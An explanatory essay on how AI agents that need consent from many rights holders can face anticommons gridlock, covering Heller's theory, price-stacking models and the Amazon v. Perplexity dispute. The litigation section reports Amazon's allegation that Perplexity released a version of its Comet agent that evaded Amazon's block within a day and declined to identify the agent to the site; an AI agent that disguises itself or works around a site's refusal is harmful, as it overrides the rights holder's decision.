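# AI agents that need many permissions: anticommons gridlock and ways to clear consent

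## What is an anticommons, and how can an AI agent end up in one?

An anticommons is a resource that several parties can each stop the others from using, so none of them can use it without the others' consent. The term comes from property law, and scholars have applied it to land, patents, radio spectrum and archive film. An AI agent often needs permission to finish a task from organisations it does not work for, which may have no dealings with one another. If each of them can block the task alone, it may never get done, even when they would all have gained from it.

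### An agent and the parties around it

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses the term "AI agents" for AI systems that can plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, adds that they use tools and keep working over an extended period. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, was an early commercial example. It typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser to order groceries or book flights. An agent doing this kind of work relies on other people's property, since every site it visits and every database it queries has an owner who may set terms for its use.

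The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts and whose instructions it follows. The word comes from agency law and applies to software only by analogy. The standard American restatement of agency law, which Kolt quotes, defines agency as a relationship between persons and describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On that view, when an agent asks for access to a database, the request legally comes from whoever is using the agent. Some legal scholars reject this position, and the restatement itself qualifies it with "at present".

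One agent can have several principals. In presenting its constitution for the Claude models, Anthropic lists Claude's principals as Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the users of those products. If a travel company builds a booking assistant on Claude, the company is an operator and a traveller who types into the assistant is a user.

A rights holder owns or controls something the agent needs, such as data, a patent, a copyrighted work or a website, and can allow or refuse its use. Unlike a principal, it doesn't instruct the agent. "Permission holder" is a broader term for any party whose consent an action needs, whether a principal, a rights holder or a public authority. If a hospital's agent needs to combine the hospital's patient records with a laboratory's test results, the hospital, the laboratory and an ethics committee may all be permission holders, though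 only the hospital is a principal. A veto is the power of one permission holder to stop an action alone.

### From commons to anticommons

A tragedy of the commons occurs when many parties have the right to use a resource and none has the right to exclude the others. Each takes what suits it, and together they exhaust the resource, as happens when seas are overfished. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which a team of AI agents shares a daily allowance of paid calls to an online service and uses it up well before the reset, stalling even the agents that made few calls.

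The opposite arrangement began as a thought experiment. In *Ethics, Economics, and the Law of Property*, an essay that first appeared in 1982, Michelman (2003) asked whether efficiency alone could justify private property, and he compared it with other regimes to find out. One was a state of nature, where everyone is legally free to use anything and nobody can exclude anybody. Another was the reverse, a "regulatory regime" in which everyone holds rights over every object, so nobody may use any of them "except as particularly authorized by the others". Under such a regime, each person would have a right over all the air above the earth, and no one could enter any part of it without everyone else's permission.

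Michelman left open how much authorisation a user would need. The strictest rule would require unanimous and nearly simultaneous consent, while a much laxer one would require only the consent of any two people within the same twelve months. Under the lax rule, nobody could block a use alone in all but the smallest groups, so his category is wider than what later writers call an anticommons, where each holder has a veto.

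Fennell (2004), in *Common Interest Tragedies*, credits the law professor Michael Heller with turning this imaginary regime into a category that fits real situations. In *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (1998), Heller presented anticommons property as the mirror image of the commons. Each owner in a commons may use the resource but has no right to exclude others, whereas in an anticommons many owners hold rights to exclude, and the resource is wasted through underuse. In a later essay under the same title, Heller distinguished two forms. Under "full exclusion", an unlimited number of people may block one another, and he thinks the state must then expropriate the fragments or create new kinds of rights that let people bundle them. Under "group exclusion", the number of blockers is limited, and bargaining, cooperation and regulation might each work.

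The resulting failure is called gridlock. An action whose benefits outweigh the combined losses to all parties does not happen because nobody obtains all the consents. Heller (2010), in *Gridlock Economy*, gives the example of a brother and sister who inherit a house. One wants to rent it out and the other wants to tear it down. Neither can proceed alone, so the house stands empty.

Gridlock can happen even when no owner is greedy. In the 1950s the cereal company Quaker Oats bought land in the Klondike, divided it into about twenty-one million one-square-inch parcels, and put the deeds in cereal boxes. Heller argues that if someone had found oil underneath, it would have stayed in the ground even if every owner had bargained in good faith, because finding and dealing with them all would have cost too much. Economists use the term "transaction costs" for the costs of search, negotiation and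 enforcement.

### The empty shops of Moscow

Heller developed the theory to explain why Moscow's shops still had bare shelves a year after the government privatised them, while thousands of flimsy metal kiosks on the freezing pavements outside were full of goods. The reformer Yegor Gaidar put this puzzle to Heller's team when they were in Moscow advising on land and housing markets for the World Bank, as Heller recounts in the extract on Porchlight Books' *Gridlock Economy* page.

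Heller attributed the empty storefronts to privatisation, which had split control of each shop among many bodies. He sorted the interested parties into owners, users, balance-sheet holders and regulators, and counted thirteen governmental and quasi-governmental bodies with some say over the use of commercial property. Most of these divisions dated from Soviet times, when they mattered little because agencies and firms could hardly act on their own. Once central control collapsed, a body with the power to refuse could charge for its agreement. A trader who had the agreement of twelve of the thirteen might still have no shop, whereas a kiosk required no agreement about the premises behind it. Heller wrote that the storefronts would have stayed empty even with clear property rights, little corruption and a working legal system.

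*Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons in Transition Russia* (Sawers, 2010) challenges that claim at length. No one measured how many shops actually stood empty. Sawers points out that street traders outnumber formal shops in poor cities across the world, including cities that never went through a botched privatisation. He finds more ordinary causes in Russia, starting with a lack of credit. Bank credit came to 13 per cent of national output, against 120 per cent in developed economies, and loans under $20,000 were practically unavailable. A trader might have enough money to stock a kiosk but not a shop, and a lender who didn't trust the courts could at least seize a kiosk and haul it away. Staying small and mobile also helped businesses avoid tax inspectors and gangsters. In one survey, 90 per cent of Russian managers reported paying protection money.

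The objection is strong, and it makes Moscow weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It does not entirely refute Heller's account, because some of the obstacles Sawers blames involve permissions. By his own figures, a Russian business licence in the mid-2000s took an average of twenty-two procedures and 531 days, and every procedure gave some official a chance to stall. Scarce credit and scattered vetoes probably both kept traders on the pavement, but nobody can now determine how much each contributed. Moscow is useful for showing how an anticommons forms. Cases with better records, such as the biomedical patents that Heller examined with Rebecca Eisenberg in the same year, are better suited to testing whether vetoes block much valuable activity.

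### Five datasets

Suppose a food-safety researcher asks an AI agent to trace contamination from field to shelf by combining datasets from five organisations: a grower, a processor, a haulier, a wholesaler and a retailer. The researcher needs all five datasets to follow a batch from end to end, and the result is useless if any one is missing. Each organisation owns its data and can refuse to share it, and none of them is the agent's principal.

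Suppose the combined dataset is worth $100,000 to the researcher, and sharing costs each of the five organisations $10,000 in staff time and lost confidentiality. The total cost is $50,000, which leaves a gain of $50,000 to divide. Gridlock occurs if the dataset is never created because one organisation refuses, does not reply, or asks for more than the researcher can pay.

The datasets are complements, meaning that they are useful only together. Heller compares owners who appear all at once to people who each hold one piece of a jigsaw puzzle, where nobody sees the picture until someone has bought every piece. For permissions that come one after the other, he uses the example of medieval German barons, who levied tolls from castles along the Rhine until boatmen gave up the journey. An agent may meet either pattern. It could write to all five organisations on the same morning, or it could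 get consent from four and only then discover that it also needs the retailer's.

People have long had to do this kind of work by hand. *Eyes on the Prize*, a fourteen-hour television documentary on the American civil rights movement, drew on footage from 82 archives, almost 275 photographs and some 120 songs. Many of the licences lapsed in 1987, after the first broadcast, and the film sat unseen for years. According to Heller, clearing the rights again took nearly twenty years of negotiation, $600,000 from the Ford Foundation and hundreds of thousands more from other donors. The gridlock ended when the rights holders agreed, but few projects could spend that much money and time.

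### Two problems that look similar

An agent can also get stuck when its principals give conflicting instructions, which requires a different remedy. Suppose the researcher has a co-director who is also a principal of the agent, and one of them tells the agent to keep the names of individual farms while the other tells it to delete them. The agent may have all the data it needs, but it lacks a rule about whose instruction counts. Its developer or its principals can supply one by ranking the instructions. Ranking principals would not help with the five organisations, because they are not instructing the agent.

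Or suppose that a single company owned all five datasets and asked $120,000 for them. The researcher would refuse and a worthwhile project would be lost, but the company could save the deal by lowering its price. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes failures of this type between AI agents that bargain over licences. In one, a creator's agent offers a discount only after three refusals, but the buyer's agent leaves after two. In another, a dozen buyers' agents ask for the same content at once, the creator's agent interprets this as high demand and raises its price, and the buyers refuse. These losses are real, but they don't result from an anticommons, because there is only one owner to satisfy.

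When the owners are separate, no one of them can fix the problem alone. If the haulier gave its records away, the other four could still refuse, and economists have shown formally that prices set separately can add up to more than a single owner would have charged. An anticommons therefore arises only when an action needs the consent of every one of several holders who decide independently.

Writers on AI do not always apply that last condition. *Representative Litigation Settlement Agreements in Artificial Intelligence Copyright Infringement Disputes* (2026) finds a tragedy of the anticommons in the training of generative models, because the training sets contain hundreds of thousands of works and dealing with their scattered owners would be prohibitively expensive. The expense is real, but the label fits loosely, because a language model still works if its training set lacks one novel,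 so no single novelist can block it. *Bartz*, the dispute at the centre of that analysis, arose because Anthropic had taken books from pirate libraries, so the books were not lying unused either. The dispute led to a settlement of $1.5 billion.

### When a refusal is right

Gridlock means only the loss of actions worth taking, so not every blocked action counts. Suppose the retailer's records in the example would reveal its suppliers' prices to competitors, so that sharing them would cost it $70,000. With the other figures unchanged, the total cost would be $110,000 for a dataset worth $100,000. The retailer would lose more than everyone else together would gain, so its veto would prevent a bad project and would not count as gridlock, however much it frustrated the researcher.

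Writers can easily lose this distinction when they look mainly at the uses that did not happen. Heller counts the homeowners who blocked new runways at Chicago's O'Hare airport among his examples of gridlock. But those homeowners would have had to live with the noise, and whether their resistance was wasteful depends on how that burden compares with the delays passengers suffered. Sawers makes the general point that "underuse" is a value judgement, because someone must first decide how much use would be right. The standard need not be money. Michelman separated efficiency from questions of distribution and rights, and a person may be entitled to keep a medical record private however much others would gain from seeing it.

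From the outside, a sound refusal and a wasteful one can look the same. Only the retailer knows how much it stands to lose, and the agent receives the same "no" whether the figure is $70,000 or $10,000. A retailer hoping for a larger payment also has a reason to overstate its loss. Projects that fail leave little trace because, as Heller observes of drug research, innovators do not advertise the cures they abandon.

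## Whose refusal can stop an AI agent?

Suppose an office worker asks an AI agent to choose a desk for a new colleague, buy it online and have it delivered to the colleague's home. At least six parties could stop all or part of this ordinary task.

| Party | How it can refuse | What gives the refusal force |
|---|---|---|
| The worker, who is the user | Declines to confirm the order, or shuts the agent down | Control over the agent, and the agent's own rules about when to ask |
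| The employer, or the operator that built the agent | Withholds the company card, a login or a software tool | Technical controls and contracts |
| The developer of the underlying model | Trains the model to decline some requests, or closes the account | The agent's own rules, and the developer's terms for its customers |
| The online shop | Blocks the agent, or forbids agents in its terms | Technical blocks, contract and sometimes legislation |
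| A magazine whose desk reviews the agent wants to read | Puts the reviews behind a paywall, or refuses a licence | Copyright law, contract and technical blocks |
| The colleague whose address the agent needs | Objects, or withdraws consent | Data protection law |

These refusals differ in strength. A technical block works at once, whether or not the party behind it has any right to refuse. A contract binds only those who agreed to it, and someone usually has to sue to enforce it. The developer's rules apply on every site the agent visits, while a shop controls only its own site.

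The magazine and the colleague, the last two parties in the table, can stop the agent only in some cases. Copyright protects the magazine's wording and photographs but not the facts in its reviews, so the agent needs no copyright licence to report that a desk is 140 centimetres wide. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation needs one of six legal grounds, such as consent, to process personal data. If the employer relies on consent to hold the colleague's address, the colleague can withdraw that consent at any time and so has a veto. If it relies on another ground, such as its legitimate interests, the colleague may object but will not always win.

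Courts have examined the shop's refusal of AI agents more closely than any other party's, in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity.

### How the Comet assistant shops

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer and has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can carry out tasks on websites. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, the browser requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it, as any browser would. The Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. The Assistant follows them in the user's browser, which sends any resulting request to Amazon.

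Perplexity's servers therefore direct the shopping without contacting Amazon's servers directly. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the appeals judges thought a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital-rights group, and four other organisations gave the clearest account of this arrangement.

Before Comet was released, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use Amazon's store, as the law firm Ropes & Gray recounts in *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a distinctive user-agent string, the line of text that identifies a browser to a website. Amazon could have used such a string to recognise the Assistant and block it.

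Amazon then tried a technical block. In its complaint, quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleged that it put up a barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within twenty-four hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September and also sent a letter demanding that the company stop. It sued on 4 November, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person.

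### The injunction of March 2026

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and under a similar California law. To win under the federal act, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or exceeded its authorisation, and obtained information from it. Amazon also had to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

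On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems while the case continues. She also ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. A summary on the legal-news site Mondaq quotes her as finding "strong evidence" of a violation, though she also considered the question close.

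Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision about a company that brought people's social-media accounts together in one place. Facebook users had let Power Ventures into their accounts, but the court held the company liable because it continued after Facebook told it to stop. Applied to agents, that reasoning requires consent from both the user and the platform. Chesney found that Perplexity lacked Amazon's authorisation whether or not customers had allowed the Assistant into their accounts, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

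The injunction never took effect. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western United States, paused it on 17 March, the day it was due to begin.

### Why the appeals court vacated it

On 4 August, a three-judge panel threw out the injunction and sent the case back to the district court. Judge Milan Smith's opinion depended on the meaning of "access", which the panel understood as entering a computer system. Perplexity's servers did not communicate with Amazon's, so the company had not entered Amazon's system directly.

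Amazon argued that Perplexity had accessed its computers through the Assistant, because Perplexity's servers told the Assistant what to do. The judges rejected this argument. The act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. The judges read "whoever" to mean a person, and they called the Assistant "a tool, not a person". On their reading, the user accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and Perplexity did not access them merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions.

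The judges also considered the consequences of Amazon's reading of the act. Because the act carries criminal as well as civil penalties, courts resolve its ambiguities against liability, a principle called the rule of lenity. If Perplexity had broken the law, its customers might have committed a crime by helping it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini writes in *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) that the judges also considered such a use far from the act's purpose of preventing hacking.

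The claim under the California statute failed for the same reason. The statute defines access more broadly, but it still applies to the person who gains or causes the access, and the panel had decided that person was the user.

A preliminary injunction also depends on the harm each side would suffer. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product for a customer, but the panel found this evidence weak and abstract. It was equally unconvinced by Amazon's security concerns. Smith wrote that an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology. Perplexity had claimed that Amazon sued to suppress a rival product that threatened Amazon's advertising and its efforts to sell customers more. The judges did not need to decide whether that was true to find that Amazon had shown little harm.

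Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court rejected the company's latest bid on 10 September and left the August ruling in place.

### Where the ruling stops

The panel decided who accessed Amazon's computers, without deciding whether a customer's permission overrides Amazon's refusal to authorise access. *Power Ventures* therefore remains a legal risk for agents that contact websites from their developers' servers. OpenAI's Operator, for example, ran its browser on OpenAI's computers, so a court could treat it quite differently from Comet even if both agents made the same purchase.

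The distinction suits a law about entering computers, but it is an odd way to decide whose consent an agent needs, because the shop gains or loses the same from a sale whether the browser runs in a data centre or on a laptop. As agents need less direction, it may also become harder to say that the user is the one acting. Cooley notes that the panel left room for a different result where an AI company has more control over its agent. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, expects courts to look closely at what the makers of agents do for their users. He writes that there is an "undefined and currently invisible line" beyond which the maker becomes the legally relevant actor.

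Amazon also has claims that do not depend on the hacking statutes. A footnote in the opinion preserves its ability to control access through its terms of service. Amazon could also claim trespass to chattels (interference with someone's movable property, here servers) or wrongful interference with its customer contracts. The panel also left open claims under the federal law against bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works.

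In an earlier case, LinkedIn stopped the data company hiQ with a contract claim after losing its argument under the hacking act. hiQ collected information from public LinkedIn profiles, and the Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that this was not access without authorisation. LinkedIn then pursued hiQ for breaching its user agreement. The district court found a breach, and the case ended that December when hiQ agreed to a permanent injunction and to pay $500,000 in damages.

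Relying on contract has a drawback for Amazon, because the people who most clearly agreed to its terms are its own customers. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now pursue them instead of Perplexity. He worries that if many sites used contracts in this way, people could face serious legal trouble unless they checked that they had permission to visit every service they use. But he also acknowledges that Amazon had made its wishes plain and that site operators need some power to keep out hostile visitors.

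An older case suggests that a website can sometimes sue the company behind the software instead of the users. In 2007 Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers quickly buy scarce concert tickets. Goldman had understood that the brokers ran the software, with some continuing help from RMG. The reasoning in *Perplexity* leaves unclear whether Ticketmaster should have sued only the brokers, or whether Amazon should win against Perplexity on one of those other theories.

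### Amazon's next refusals

On the evening of Sunday 20 September 2026, before the courts had settled the question, Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant that Meta had just launched. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from it. People who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorised agent was breaching conditions "to which our customers have agreed". *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity the next day, accusing it of misleading the appeals court. Amazon relied on contract law for both moves, but the hacking claims might be worth arguing again if new evidence changed the court's understanding of how Perplexity's servers work.

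Amazon said it refused Muse because the agent does not identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, and collects account data. Meta had said at the launch that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. Amazon also complained that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. An Amazon spokesperson compared Muse to a food-delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part.

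Some of these reasons concern harm to customers, and others concern Amazon's control over how they shop. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who will control the customer relationship when agents do the buying. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too.

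After the August ruling, a shopper who wants to use an agent on Amazon still needs permission from the same parties as before. The ruling weakened one of the legal threats behind Amazon's refusal, for agents built like Comet, but left the contract and the technical block in place. However, a site can only block agents it recognises. An agent that identifies itself is easier to refuse than one that passes for an ordinary browser, which gives developers a reason not to identify their agents.

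One shop's refusal does not create an anticommons. If Amazon turns away a customer's agent, the customer can visit the site in person or send the agent to another shop. How often agents meet several refusals that they cannot work around depends partly on how many sites refuse.

### How many websites say no

Most counts of refusals concern crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk for search engines or AI training. A site can ask crawlers to stay out by listing them in a file called robots.txt, but they can ignore the request.

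*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) tracked changes in the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 web domains whose pages appear in widely used AI training sets. In one year, from 2023 to 2024, new robots.txt restrictions closed off about 5 per cent of all the text in C4, a large collection of web pages, and at least 28 per cent of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45 per cent of the collection.

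The gap between 5 and 28 per cent means that refusals cluster among the sources AI developers most want. Longpre and colleagues found that a site's terms of service and its robots.txt file often disagree, so a program that reads only the file may proceed as if it had permission when the terms refuse it.

News sites refuse AI crawlers more often than most other sites do. Fletcher (2024), in *How Many News Websites Block AI Crawlers?*, checked the robots.txt files of the most widely used news sites in ten countries. By the end of 2023, 48 per cent blocked OpenAI's crawlers and 24 per cent blocked Google's AI crawler. The share blocking OpenAI ranged from 79 per cent in the United States to 20 per cent in Mexico and Poland.

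Active blocking was much rarer across the whole web. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, reported in *Declare Your AIndependence* (2024) that AI bots had visited about 39 per cent of the million most popular sites on its network. Only about 3 per cent of those million sites blocked or challenged them. Many owners had probably never considered the matter. In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. After a change like this, thousands of owners can refuse crawlers by doing nothing, without any of them having decided that the crawlers do harm.

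These figures are from 2023 and 2024, and they measure attitudes to crawlers better than attitudes to agents. A publisher may block a program that copies its whole archive but welcome one that buys a subscription for a reader. Amazon, by contrast, is in a dispute with Perplexity and Meta over agents that act for paying customers, an objection that a robots.txt count would not capture. No comparable count exists for agents that work inside a user's browser, partly because many sites cannot tell them from people.

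### Is licensing content for AI an anticommons?

Ponton (2024) claims that licensing content for AI is an anticommons. The claim has some support, because the works in a training set have many scattered owners, and negotiating over most single works would cost far more than they are worth.

The main reply is that scattered rights have not made licensing impossible, since companies are striking voluntary deals. OpenAI reached agreements with the Associated Press and Axel Springer in 2023, and with the *Financial Times* and News Corp in 2024. Amazon, which spent much of 2026 trying to keep other companies' agents off its shopping site, agreed in 2025 to pay the *New York Times* for the use of its journalism in AI products.

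The deals disprove the strongest version of the claim, but they are a poor test of the weaker one. Each involves an owner with a large archive and lawyers to negotiate, so one signature covers many works. For a photographer with a few hundred pictures online, a separate negotiation would cost more than the licence is worth.

A more basic objection is that a general model can do without any one newspaper or novelist, so none of them can block it alone. Owners do have that power when an agent's task requires specific works. A systematic review in medicine, for example, is meant to cover every relevant study on a question. An agent preparing one may need articles from a dozen publishers, and it cannot substitute another trial for a missing one. If one publisher refuses, the review can still appear, but the gap could change its conclusion. Ponton's claim therefore fits some of the work people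 now give to agents better than it fits the training of the models behind them.

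## Why do separate vetoes block uses that would benefit everyone?

An agent that needs articles from a dozen publishers can fail to get them even if all twelve want to sell. Each publisher sets its own price, and the total may exceed what the agent's principal will pay. In 1838, the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot found that two firms, each selling one part of a product, together charge more than a single firm would charge for the whole. This increase, called price stacking, is the best-understood cause of gridlock. Depoorter and Vanneste, in *Putting Humpty Dumpty Back Together*, trace anticommons theory back to Cournot's result.

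### Two permits for one car park

Heller wrote in a 1998 article that nobody had yet built a formal economic model of the anticommons. Buchanan and Yoon supplied one in *Symmetric Tragedies* (2000). They imagine a vacant lot beside a village, with plenty of other parking a mile away. One person issues green permits and another issues red permits, and a driver needs one of each colour to park there.

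Let Q be the number of cars and P the total price of parking. Drivers will pay

P = a − bQ,

where a is the value of a space when the lot is empty and b measures how fast that value falls as the lot fills. Suppose that n people each issue a permit of a different colour, at no cost to themselves, and that each sets a price while taking the others' prices as given.

Take one of these holders, and let S be the sum of the other holders' prices. If she charges p, the number of cars is (a − p − S)/b and her income is p(a − p − S)/b. A higher price brings in more from each car but drives some cars away. Her income peaks where these two effects balance, at p = (a − S)/2. The other holders face the same problem, so they all settle on the same price and S equals (n − 1)p. Substituting that into the formula for her best price gives

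p = a/(n + 1).

Drivers then pay a total of na/(n + 1). Use falls to (a/b)/(n + 1), and the holders' joint income is n(a²/b)/(n + 1)². The table sets a and b at 1.

| Number of holders | Price each charges | Total price | Use | Holders' joint income | Users' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.222 | 0.056 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0.139 | 0.014 |

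As the number of holders grows, each charges less, but the total price rises. If five holders each charge a third of what a single owner would, the parking lot gets a third as many cars as it would under that owner. With very many holders, both use and income approach zero.

The last column does not apply to the car park. All drivers there are alike, and each pays exactly what a space is worth, so only the holders lose. *Fragmentation in Property*, by Schulz, Parisi and Depoorter, has a version in which users lose too. Two firms own complementary patents, and some users value the technology more than others do. The prices are the same as in the car park. Each firm charges 1/3, so the technology costs 2/3, while a single owner would charge 1/2 for both patents. Users who value the technology at between 1/2 and 2/3 would buy from a single owner but go without when there are two, and those who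 still buy pay more.

### Why nobody cuts the price

Although everyone loses when the holders charge too much, no holder lowers her price alone because she would lose income while the other holders and the users gained. Suppose two patent owners each charge 1/3 and earn 0.111. If one cuts her price to 1/4, use rises from 1/3 to 5/12 and their joint income rises from 0.222 to 0.243. But her own income falls to 0.104, while the other owner, whose price hasn't changed, now earns 0.139.

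Each owner would do better if both charged 1/4, earning 0.125. This is hard to sustain without a binding agreement, because when one owner charges 1/4, the other earns the most by raising her price to 3/8. She then earns 0.141 and her partner earns 0.094.

The sellers of red and green permits do not compete with each other, because a driver who finds the red permit too expensive cannot use a second green one instead. They therefore have no reason to undercut one another, as rival sellers do when more of them enter a market. Buchanan and Yoon point out that competition between ordinary firms passes income from sellers to buyers, whereas the income lost in the car park goes to nobody.

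They chose a car park because it can also fail through overuse. If five people could each bring in as many cars as they liked and none could exclude the others, use would rise to 5/6 and joint income would again be 0.139. Too many users waste as much as too many vetoes, although the match is exact only when demand is linear.

A crowded car park needs some limit on use, and in this model a single owner picks the best one. Information is different because a dataset does not get crowded. Once it exists, everyone who values it could have a copy without leaving less for anyone else. With the numbers in the table, free use of patents or data that cost nothing to share would create a total value of 0.5. A single owner's price reduces that to 0.375, and five separate prices reduce it to 0.153. Even one owner therefore restricts use too much, and Schulz and colleagues accept that unified ownership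 may fall short of the ideal. Somebody still has to pay for gathering the data, which is the usual argument for letting owners charge.

### Asking in turn

The holders in these examples set their prices at the same time. When an agent meets them one after another, as the Rhine boatmen met the barons, each holder after the first may know what the previous one charged.

Schulz and colleagues describe an author who sets a fee per copy and a publisher who then sets the price of the book. If the publisher charges p, a share 1 − p of readers buy. Given the author's fee f, the publisher earns most by charging (1 + f)/2. The author foresees this and earns most with a fee of 1/2. The publisher then charges 3/4, and a quarter of readers buy the book. An author who sold directly would have charged 1/2 and sold to half of all readers. Author and publisher together earn 0.1875, less than the 0.25 the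 author could have earned alone.

Use is also lower than the 1/3 that resulted when two holders set prices at the same time. The author can charge a high fee because the publisher will respond by taking a smaller margin. If five firms in a chain each added a margin this way, only one reader in thirty-two would buy.

Taking turns can also reduce the loss. Schulz and colleagues prove that it does when each party's contribution, such as effort or access, makes the other's more valuable. The first party then has a reason to be generous, because that encourages the second to give more. Whether an agent should approach holders together or one at a time therefore depends partly on what it is asking them for.

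The terms of a consent can waste value even when everyone agrees to them. In another of their examples, a landowner wants to build a hotel on an orchard where a neighbour has the right to graze sheep. The neighbour agrees in return for half of the hotel's revenue. The landowner then keeps only half of what extra work brings in, and so puts in half as much effort as a sole owner would. The hotel gets built, but its revenue net of effort is a quarter lower than it could have been. An agent that buys permissions with a percentage of future income could create the same problem for its principal.

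### Refusals without a price

Many permission holders are not selling anything. In Sardinia in early 1999, Buchanan heard about an entrepreneur who wanted to build a resort combining a beach with a hunting reserve. The plan needed permits from several regional agencies, including a tourist board, a hotel and restaurant agency and a wildlife protection agency. Officials at such agencies may have no interest in permit income, and the law may let them refuse only for cause. Buchanan and Yoon concede that their pricing model captures only part of this behaviour.

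A project that needs many approvals can be blocked even when nobody is trying to extract money. Suppose it needs twenty, and each authority decides independently and says yes 95 per cent of the time. All twenty will say yes only about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). With five authorities, the figure would be 77 per cent. To give a project that needs twenty approvals a 95 per cent chance, each authority would have to approve 99.7 per cent of requests.

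The calculation assumes that the authorities decide independently. If all twenty apply the same test to the same facts, a project that satisfies one will probably satisfy the rest, and the chance of success could be close to 95 per cent. Some refusals will also be right, so not every failure is gridlock.

Such vetoes can arise inside a single organisation without anyone having granted them. McCarter, Kopelman and colleagues (2012), in *Too Many Cooks Spoil the Broth*, argue that employees come to feel they own shared resources, such as a laboratory or a donor database, and guard them with passwords, locks and procedures, often to stop colleagues from overusing them. If several departments do this to the same resource, none of them may be able to use it well. The argument is theoretical, and McCarter and colleagues do not measure how often this happens. But a company's own agent could easily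 need passwords from several departments for a single task.

### The cost of asking

David (2009) distinguishes price stacking from the costs of search and negotiation, which are the obstacle in Heller's Klondike example. In the food-safety example, if dealing with each of the five organisations cost the researcher $11,000, the total of $55,000 would exceed the $50,000 gain. An AI agent might reduce these costs a great deal, since it can search registers and draft letters cheaply. Price stacking would remain, because the organisations would still set their prices separately.

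The cost of applying matters more when approval is uncertain. Suppose a project with the same $50,000 gain needs the twenty approvals described above, and each application costs $1,000. With a 36 per cent chance of getting them all, the expected gain is about $18,000, which is less than the $20,000 cost of applying for all twenty at once. Applying for one at a time and stopping at the first refusal would reduce the expected cost to about $12,800 and make the attempt worthwhile, but twenty decisions in a row could take years.

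### Holding out

A holder may also delay agreement to capture more of the gain, a risk that Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues call the holdout problem in *A Laboratory Study of Holdout and Efficiency in a Multilateral Bargaining Game*. Holdout differs from price stacking because the holder is bargaining over one particular project, whereas a patent owner may charge every customer the same price.

Suppose the researcher pays the grower, the processor, the haulier and the wholesaler $12,000 each, with no right to a refund. She has spent $48,000 on four datasets that are useless without the retailer's. The complete set is worth $100,000 to her, so she would rather pay the retailer $99,000 than go without it. She would then have spent $147,000 on something worth $100,000. If she expects this, she will not pay the grower in the first place.

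Economists call this risk the exposure problem. A contingent contract removes it by making each payment depend on all five organisations agreeing. The researcher then owes nothing until the retailer signs, and will pay the retailer no more than $52,000, the amount left after the other four payments. The retailer still has a reason to hold out, because sharing costs it only $10,000 and it could get up to $52,000.

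Miceli and Segerson (2011) show that holdout, and the delays it causes, can arise even when everyone has full information, including about what the buyer can afford. In their analysis, a buyer bargains with one landowner after another, and holdout results from commitments made along the way and from the low value of an incomplete site. Private information about costs and values adds further reasons for bargaining to fail.

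### Asking prices among students

Depoorter and Vanneste tested the pricing theory by surveying about three hundred first-year students at Ghent University. Each student imagined being one of five owners of a resource whose five parts each had a market value of $50. The students then named a price for selling one part to a buyer. Different students were told that the buyer needed two, three, four or all five parts.

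The average price per part rose from $64.60 when the buyer needed two parts to $69.50 for three, $76.30 for four and $100.10 for all five, with twenty students in each group. A buyer who needed all five would have paid about $500 for parts worth $250. The largest increase came at the last step, when the students knew that the buyer needed every part.

In another survey, 84 students learned how much profit the buyer would make from all five parts. When the profit was between $300 and $10,000, they asked for about a quarter of it on average. Five such requests add up to more than the whole profit, and at a profit of $10,000 they came to $12,300. An equal split among the five owners and the buyer would have given each a sixth.

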